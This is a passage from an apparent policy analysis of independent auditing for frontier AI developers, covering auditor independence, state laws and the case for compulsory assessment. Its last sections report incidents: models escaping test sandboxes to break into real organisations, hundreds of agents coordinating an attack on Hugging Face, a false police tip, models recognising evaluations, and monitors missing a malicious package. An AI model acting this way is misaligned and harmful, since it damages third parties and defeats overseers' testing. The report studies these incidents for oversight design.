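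This finding is about how developers arranged the audits and does not show that their control made the conclusions wrong. Showing that would require knowing the right answers and comparing auditors who work under different arrangements, as a group of economists did with pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant hired and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors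 were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of the plants under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
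- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. These "back-checks" were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

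Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, which lowers the figure to about 6%. The old system was especially prone to missing violations of the limit on particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research network behind the study, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke this limit when 59% did.

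Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator penalized violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of those where it was less than one and a half times over.

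Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but two results hint that accuracy pay and back-checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, and auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a back-check. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though both estimates are tentative. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment everywhere, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits a plant.

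### What carries over to a handful of developers

The same firm reported differently depending on who hired, paid and checked it. This is the most transferable result, because nothing about it is specific to chimneys. It is a good reason not to rely on an assessor's reputation for integrity, even if that reputation is well deserved.

The effect may differ in size for AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors competed on price for work that hardly anyone checked, whereas many AI evaluators took up the work because they worry about the risks. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but add, citing recent American history, that this concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

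Random assignment also works differently when there are few assessors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms shared hundreds of plants. If only three teams can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer can guess which team it will get and will soon face the same team again. It still could not dismiss a team for an unfavorable report, which is probably the larger part of the benefit.

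Back-checks need something that two people can measure separately. A second team could rerun the security tasks from the ransomware example, but it could not measure how many gangs will use Rowan next year. Two honest assessors may therefore disagree about the risk, and paying them for the accuracy of such forecasts would make little sense.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant over a bad reading, whereas a bad audit report in Illinois carries no penalty in itself.

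### The record of platform audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a closer comparison, since its audits cover large technology companies and include their assessments of risk. The platform hires and pays the auditor. The draft law already included this arrangement when the Counter Extremism Project (2021) asked legislators to separate auditing from consulting. The final Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform. An auditor must also commit not to sell the platform any services other than audits for 12 months after the audit. According to EU Reporter, however, the platform itself has to verify that its auditor is independent.

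EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviewed most of the reports and found them unambitious. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, saying that the European Commission was investigating and might have contrary evidence. EY had also agreed with Meta not to interpret the law, so it used Meta's definitions of words in the Act such as "timely". The Act entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's setting for this did not stay on, but EY did not mention the problem.

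Auditors mostly checked whether the platforms had followed the right procedure in their risk assessments. EY inspected the criteria that YouTube used to score its risks, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned them. EY also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms. An auditor in Illinois could treat a developer's safety framework similarly.

According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, eight platforms were all found to comply with the rule on labelling influencers' advertisements, although their auditors had interpreted it differently. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* describes similar inconsistencies in audits of recommender systems, where platforms and auditors had each developed their own definitions and methods.

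X, formerly Twitter, was the exception. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on its handling of systemic risk even though the Commission was investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations in this area and hired BDO for the next round. BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, followed the group's guidance and withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation.

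This is a single case. X may have had other reasons to switch, and it may have been less compliant than the other platforms, which would partly explain FTI's harsher report. But every other auditor could see that X had replaced the only firm to criticise a client's risk management.

The auditors were not uniformly lenient. Gjorgjiev (2026) found at least one negative conclusion in every first-round report except Wikipedia's, and negative opinions for 19 of 23 platforms in the second round. KPMG (2026), which performs these audits itself, found that only 11% of individual opinions were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. Both sets of figures can be correct because auditors give each platform a separate opinion on each of many duties. The fall to 6% is weak evidence that platforms behaved better, since the count would also fall if BDO reached no conclusion where FTI had reached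 a negative one.

In the first round, only X received a negative opinion on the two articles about systemic risk, so the other platforms' failures must have concerned other duties. Auditors were apparently willing to fault a client on some points, but hardly ever on its judgement of risk, the part that matters most for foundation models. The reviews do not show how far this happened because the client paid the auditor. Vague duties and the auditors' fear of liability may have contributed as much.

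### Remedies and their costs

**Pooled fees.** Developers would pay into a fund that pays the assessors. Brundage and colleagues say that the company under audit must not pay for audits at their third level of assurance, and they wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. The levy could be small. If five developers each had revenue of $20 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year, or $2 million per company, which could pay for a level 2 audit of each. Somebody would have to run the fund and set the fees, and a fee below the real cost of the work would recreate Gujarat's old problem. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about the largest catastrophes.

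**Assignment by a regulator.** If a regulator assigns the assessor, the developer no longer chooses it, as it still would if fees were only pooled. The regulator would need to match expertise before drawing lots, or it might send a specialist in deceptive behaviour to a model whose main danger is biological. Once it has also excluded teams that are busy or have a conflict of interest, only two may be left. A regulator under political pressure could also pick a friendly assessor, which is why Gujarat left the choice to software.

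**Disclosure of finances.** Publishing contracts, fees and shareholdings is easy and lets readers give a report less weight if its assessor has a conflict of interest, but it does not remove the conflict. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would assess, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few experts. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. Employees who leave a private company may find it hard to sell their shares quickly.

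Other industries go further and limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm would need at least ten equal clients to meet the first limit and seven to meet the second. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest setting a higher limit or having audit firms also work for other AI companies. Selling consulting to the developers they audit would create another conflict of interest.

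A researcher who hopes to join a developer soon has a reason to assess it leniently. A cooling-off period between assessing a developer and joining it weakens that reason, and a similar wait for people leaving the developer keeps them from judging their own work. Both waits reduce the number of available assessors in a field where specialised evaluators probably number only a few hundred. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. The subcontractor could then do the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead should sign the findings.

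**Rotation.** Regular changes of auditor did not stop false reports in Gujarat, because the next auditor also wanted the plant's money. X's switch shows that a change can even help the client when the client picks the replacement. Rotation also loses what a team has learned about a client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where that knowledge is hard to rebuild. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer can neither end early nor renew, would keep most of the knowledge and remove the reward for leniency.

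**Liability.** If victims or investors could sue a careless assessor, it would have a reason to work more carefully. But it would also have a reason to report less, as the platform auditors seem to have done. A non-profit with 20 staff could not survive one large claim. Brundage and colleagues propose legally protecting assessors who work in good faith and follow established practice. Any penalty also depends on somebody discovering the bad work. Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, but it rarely had a second measurement to compare with theirs.

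None of these remedies stops a developer from suppressing a report. Ziosi and colleagues list a legal right to publish critical findings as a remedy for that, which would need an exception for details that could help an attacker.

Back-checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy, because they work even while developers still choose and pay their assessors. A second team could repeat one in five of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team which ones. The developer would have to give access twice, and in a small field the second team might hesitate to embarrass colleagues who will check its own work next year. Gujarat avoided the second problem by using colleges that never competed with the auditors for the same plants. Government institutes could do the back-checks for AI, since they do not compete for developers' fees.

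## Who is qualified to assess, and who decides

An assessor with no ties to a developer may still not know how to test whether a model would help with biological weapons. The EU's code of practice and the Illinois audit law therefore require assessors to be competent as well as independent. Under both, the developer is the first to judge whether the assessor it wants to appoint meets these requirements. California passed two laws in 2026 that will give the state a role in deciding who qualifies, but neither is likely to produce a list of approved auditors by January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty begins.

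### The tests in the EU and Illinois

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets criteria for outside evaluators in an appendix and defines "independent external" in its glossary. The Illinois General Assembly put most of its rules for auditors into one paragraph.

| | EU code | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "Significant domain expertise" in the risk, plus skill and experience in evaluating models | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety |
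| Method | Rigorous, reproducible tests that bring out the model's full abilities | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Security | Suitable security protocols and a promise to protect confidential information | No entry test, but the developer may impose security rules |
| Money | No financial dependence on the developer | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay does not depend on the result |
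| Control | No operational or management dependence, and freedom to reach its own conclusions | An "independent" audit, with conflicts of interest listed in the report |

The EU code gives several indications that a member of an evaluation team has relevant expertise: a relevant PhD, recognised publications, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. Any one of these may be enough. The code is vaguer about the size of the team. A developer may rely on the evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff, and would not have to question it even if the team were too small for the job.

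The code sets no threshold for financial dependence either, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earns a quarter of its income from one developer would qualify. A strict reading of "operational dependence" would exclude nearly every experienced evaluator, because they all rely on developers for access. The European Commission can settle such questions in a taskforce of the code's signatories, which the AI Office chairs, but those signatories are the companies that appoint the evaluators.

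The Illinois wording comes from accountancy, where "generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning, but frontier AI safety has no equivalent. An accounting firm could apply its profession's general rules on gathering evidence and writing an opinion, but it could not use them to judge whether a company's test of its model's ability to help with biological weapons was hard enough. Read literally, the competence test also requires only that the auditor has hired safety experts before, not that any of them will work on this audit.

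"Financial interest" clearly covers shares, but the Act does not specify whether it covers a large consulting contract. It also does not stop auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or from joining the developer the month after an audit.

Few existing bodies would pass both tests easily. METR and Apollo Research have the experience to meet the EU's criteria for loss of control, one of four risks that the code singles out, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In Illinois they would also have to show that they can run a formal audit. EY, Deloitte and KPMG could probably meet the Illinois requirements by contracting with a few specialists, but for the EU they would need people who have tested models themselves. A university biosecurity group may know more about pathogens than any of these organisations but lack the secure computers. The UK's AI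 Security Institute should meet the EU's criteria, but the Illinois Act is written for auditors that a developer can hire, which a foreign government body is unlikely to be.

### California's two laws and Virginia's study

California's governor approved SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status for private auditors called "independent verification organisation" (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants will submit their qualifications along with the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, and the law sets no date for the first designation.

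The independence criteria closely follow the wording of the EU's code, except that they leave out financial dependence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the findings. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and nothing in the text requires a developer to hire an IVO. Developers do have a modest reason to commission an audit, because if somebody later sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

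Earlier, more ambitious versions included a state commission on AI standards, as well as audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a summer analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators dropped both. The agency will instead consult working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge is hard to replace, but their employers will be among the companies that IVOs assess, so it matters that the agency writes the final criteria.

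AB 1405 imposes requirements on auditors rather than developers. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining a state registry. To register, an auditor pays a fee and files its contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and its operating procedure. The law does not require an examination. A registration number will therefore show only that the auditor has completed these steps, though customers may take it to mean more despite the disclaimer the registry must carry.

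The law's rules of conduct are more demanding. Registered auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. They may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but under the final text they can start negotiating for one the day after the audit ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from these rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

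An audit is covered if it checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model helps people make weapons would often not be covered, so an incompetent tester could still sell such tests without registering. "State law" in a California statute normally means California law, which would also exclude the Illinois audit. But a developer will probably use much the same safety framework in both states, and a cautious auditor would register anyway.

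Running the registry may be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If only 50 auditors joined and their fees had to cover the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a small non-profit could hardly afford. But many more may join, because the law covers audits of all kinds of AI.

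Virginia has only commissioned a study. As introduced, HB 797 would have had the state's IT agency license IVOs with help from an advisory board, according to a summary by VPAP (2026), which tracks the state's politics. The final act directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible, and the commission must look into licensing only if it recommends one (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the work has a budget of $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026).

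The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. That is possible, but the coalition took part in the debates over these laws. It also describes the study as an instruction to recommend licensing, which goes beyond the law's text.

Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, appears to be behind several of these efforts. It was the source of California's bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom (2026) also welcomed the Virginia law, which provides for a study and so could win broad support more easily than a licensing law. It passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.

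Stanford CRFM's 2023 proposal would have given the regulator much more control:

| Scheme | What the public body checks | What an assessor cannot do without approval |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 designation | Expertise, methods and independence | Work as an IVO, which no law requires anyone to hire |
| AB 1405 registration | That the auditor has filed the required information | Conduct covered audits |
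| Virginia's HB 797 | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Certification by the AI Office (Stanford, 2023) | Independence and qualifications | Audit a high-impact model as the law requires |

Certification combined a real check of auditors with a duty to use those who passed. California has split the two between separate laws, so an auditor could fail to become an IVO in 2028, then register in 2029 and legally conduct covered audits.

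### When an assessor does bad work

Suppose an auditor certifies that a developer ran all twelve tests it promised in its safety framework, but the auditor opened the records of only four. Two years later, one of the auditor's employees reveals this.

The Illinois Act provides no penalty for the auditor. Even if the auditor had deceived the developer too, the attorney general could sue the developer, arguing that it never had the audit the law requires. The developer might then sue the auditor under their contract. Proving what happened could be difficult, because the developer may forbid auditors to copy or keep materials, and the Act does not require auditors to keep their working papers. Under the EU's code, the AI Office could likewise question the developer's compliance but could not discipline the evaluator.

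California's registry would handle the case better. AB 1405 protects the employee from retaliation and requires the auditor to keep the evidence for its findings for ten years. The agency could investigate, give the auditor a chance to contest the charge or fix the problem, then remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. If the auditor were a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy would investigate instead. Under SB 813, an IVO could also lose its designation for a misleading report or a conflict of interest, but it could keep auditing without the designation if it stayed on the registry.

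Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would be a large improvement on Illinois, where nobody is responsible for overseeing the auditors.

Removal is a harsh penalty in a small field, however. If only three teams in the country can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a regulator will hesitate to remove one over a poor report. The Transparency Coalition cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron as proof that bad work can destroy an auditor, but such a collapse should also worry a regulator with only three auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues' plan to accredit auditors by specialty offers a way round this problem, since an auditor could lose its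 approval for biology and keep it for cybersecurity.

### The candidates

Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the most experience with unreleased frontier models, but they are very small. Government institutes can be larger, as the UK's is, and can work with classified information about weapons. Accounting and consulting firms have far more staff than either, carry insurance, and have long experience writing formal opinions. But in the EU's platform audits, they were better at checking procedures than at judging risk.

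Academics can supply knowledge that no audit firm has in-house, and SB 813 explicitly lets universities apply to become IVOs. But universities reward publication, which conflicts with confidential work, and a professor who is teaching cannot always start when a developer has a model ready. Academics are better suited to designing tests and reviewing other people's tests than to running a yearly audit.

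The argument for consortia is that no single kind of organisation has everything an assessment needs. Miles Brundage described "dream teams" to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Such a team might combine staff from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security by attacking it, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. This is probably the best way to audit a whole company. One organisation needs to take responsibility for the conclusion, or each member may assume that another has checked the difficult part. A consortium also adds conflicts of interest, because every member has its own clients and donors.

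Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, left in October 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly in January 2026. AVERI is a think tank that works on standards and policies for auditing frontier AI companies but does not plan to conduct audits itself. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Its funders include Fathom and an AI insurance company that would benefit from audits, as well as current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers.

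By staying out of the market, AVERI avoids writing standards that favour its own services. It is still an advocate, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Brundage, is best read as an argument for an industry its authors want to see. AVERI's budget also shows that this work costs about $460,000 per employee per year, even without any model testing.

### A government assessor for five developers?

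OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal AI law would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which goes further than OpenAI's later support for the two California laws. It would also have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models and certify private assessors.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) questions whether the country needs private assessors. Governments usually rely on them when there is too much work for officials, as in the federal programme that approves cloud computing services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Khan argues that government assessors might be quicker to set up than a new certified industry, and more independent because the developer would not pay them. They would also have easier access to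 the classified information that some tests need.

A rough calculation supports Khan's position on the volume of work. If five developers each release six models a year, testing every model for each of the EU code's four main risks would take 120 evaluations. If three people spend 20 working days on each evaluation, that is 7,200 days of work a year, or about 33 full-time employees. The UK's institute has three times as many technical staff. Khan accepts that more model versions and internal uses could increase the work, and considers a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

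Recruiting the 33 people is harder than paying for them. Khan estimates that a House draft bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. At AVERI's cost per head, that would support more than 200 people. But the experts CAISI needs mostly work for frontier developers, which pay much more than a government can, and faster hiring rules would not close that pay gap. Many recruits would come from the developers and might hope to return, so a public assessor would need waiting periods and conflict-of-interest rules much like those for a private assessor.

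CAISI would also have to build secure computing facilities, write standards and invent methods for measuring risks such as loss of control at the same time. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so a shortage of staff would weaken the check just when many models were waiting. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. An agency could then delay a release through its own inefficiency, which developers would object to, but a fixed limit of a few weeks would keep the delay short.

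Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed. That concern is fair, but private auditors face the same shortage of expertise. Political pressure is a better reason to keep some assessors outside government. CAISI belongs to the department that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A developer that had quarrelled with the administration might doubt that CAISI would test it fairly, and the public might doubt a favourable result for a company the administration liked. Private assessors have no power to take a model off the market, though they can be too lenient with the companies that pay them.

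The government is the better choice for testing the most dangerous capabilities, since there is little of this work and it depends on secrets that officials already hold. It should publish its methods where it safely can, and independent teams should repeat some of the tests. Private auditors make more sense for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, which depends more on ordinary audit skills and less on classified information.

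### Enough assessors for January 2028?

Khan wrote in June 2026 that a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Illinois does not need a very large pool. If eight companies had to be audited and each audit took eight people four months, running all the audits at once would require 64 people, perhaps half of them with real knowledge of frontier models. There are probably a few hundred specialised evaluators, so this is possible in theory.

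In practice, many qualified assessors will be unavailable. Some will be busy with evaluations for the EU's code or with the embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to. Those who know a company best may also have a conflict of interest in auditing it. If METR has spent a year assessing Anthropic's risks and then audits how Anthropic handles outside assessment, it would partly be auditing its own work. Illinois has no explicit rule against this, but California's registry rules would forbid it for covered audits.

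A mandate can increase the supply of assessors. Interface, the think tank behind the 2025 position statement on the EU's code, argued that requiring outside assessment by default would give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market. When the EU required platform audits, large firms took on the work, but their reports were cautious and inconsistent.

Illinois will probably go the same way. Every large developer should be able to find an auditor by early 2028, most likely an accounting or consulting firm that has hired a few specialists. That auditor should be able to tell whether the company kept its written promises, but far fewer auditors will be able to judge whether the tests behind those promises were sound. Guidance on what "demonstrated competence" means would help, but the Act assigns no agency to write it.

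## The case for making assessment compulsory, tested premise by premise

A shortage of good assessors is a reason to phase in a mandate slowly, but it doesn't settle whether there should be one. The case for compulsion rests on four premises:

1. Developers' own assessments are not reliable enough.
2. Outsiders find what developers miss.
3. Voluntary arrangements will not supply enough outside assessment.
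4. The findings change what developers do.

Supporters conclude that the law should require outside assessment. Events in 2026 provide much better evidence on these premises than the EU's negotiators had in 2023. Even if all four are true, the conclusion also depends on whether a law would lead to the kind of assessment that produced this evidence.

### Premise 1: developers' own assessments are not reliable enough

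On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

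Further cases came to light over the next two months, some of them long after the event:

| What happened in 2026 | When | When the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August |
| Three other Claude models did so in separate tests | From April | 24 July |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | By 21 July |
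| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a murder | July | About two months later |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Its first search also missed the January case, which its staff found only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists the false tip among a group of milder cases. Models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

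Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly. Anthropic also misjudged the break-ins at first, describing them in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

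According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. The gap affected the company's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's September report is also the best evidence against this premise. The company widened its search to 481 million transcripts, reran models from chosen points in the incidents and examined their internal activity. It then published a conclusion less flattering than its first. Few outsiders could have matched that work. The incidents show that a developer can miss things, as any assessor can, but they are no evidence that Anthropic was trying to hide anything.

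But the premise holds in a modest form even if developers act in good faith. Anthropic started looking because a competitor had disclosed an incident. A developer that never looked would have had nothing to report, and its record would now seem cleaner than Anthropic's. Even a developer that tries hard can miss serious problems for months, and when a developer reports no problems, customers and regulators cannot tell whether it searched carefully or never looked.

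### Would an annual audit have caught the incidents?

An auditor who sampled transcripts would probably have missed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, of which six included a break-in. An auditor who read 500 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six, and one who read 10,000 would have had about a 36% chance. The company's automated monitors might not have helped either. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, they missed the malicious software package because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

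Checking the precautions would have worked much better. An auditor could have asked how the company knew its test machines were cut off from the internet, then tried to open a web page from one of them. That might have revealed the fault in minutes. Anthropic itself lists a careful check of internet access before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

The value of an annual audit also depends on its timing. An audit in March 2026 would have come two months after the January break-in, and fixing the fault then might have prevented the later ones, but an audit in November would have come after all of them. On average, a fault that appears at a random time will exist for six months before the next annual audit.

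The attack on Hugging Face would have been much harder to catch. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, so an auditor who checked for an open connection would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release, so an assessment required only before release would not have covered it. Catching the attack would have required someone to monitor the agents while they worked.

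An annual audit is a reasonable way to catch neglected precautions, though it is poorly suited to catching incidents. In Illinois, an audit would catch such neglect only if the developer's safety framework made specific promises about containing models during tests.

### Premise 2: outsiders find what developers miss

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful evidence because they compare the company's reasoning with an outsider's. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its benchmark scores were roughly high enough that the company could no longer easily rule this out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job.

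METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report, which also used survey results. METR had access to some non-public material. It criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

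A deeper assessment followed in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though figures near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

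The more revealing result came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but suggested that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement was defensible but sounded more certain than the company was, which only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out.

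METR and Redwood Research studied the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Before that, the public had heard of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI supplied the data and was still investigating the attack itself, so it might have reached similar figures alone, but it is less certain that it would have published them.

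Some assessments add very little. Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release but got no meaningful result because the model recognised the tests too often. That was useful information about the tests but almost no evidence of whether the model was safe. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers who have only the company's report can find weak arguments in it but can't tell whether it omits an incident.

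METR's reviews mattered even though it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. Reaching the right conclusion for poor reasons is dangerous because the company may reuse the same reasoning for a more capable model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can share the developer's blind spots. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed and suspected there was more. It still agreed that catastrophic risk was very low, and was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew that an early version of the same model had broken into outside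 systems in January. METR's statement about public use was accurate, since the break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, but the record of incidents it relied on was incomplete.

The premise is true of assessors with good access and enough time. But the evidence comes largely from one organisation, METR, and mostly from its work with Anthropic. That is too narrow a base to assume that an accounting firm would do as well on its first AI audit.

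### Premise 3: voluntary arrangements will not supply enough outside assessment

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their leading models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Most companies published evaluations of their models, but only some let third parties test the models before release. Many companies also disclosed too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests.

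The fall in the average is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The Index also measures what companies disclose, so a company that lets assessors in without disclosing it gets no credit. Its account of incentives is more useful. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that it scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. A company with those incentives would commission about as much outside assessment as its competitors.

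Voluntary assessment has grown quickly since then. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. This is the best argument against the premise, because these evaluators see far more than the Illinois law guarantees to an auditor, and no law was needed to let them in. Developers might become less open if lawyers had to approve every conversation with a compulsory auditor.

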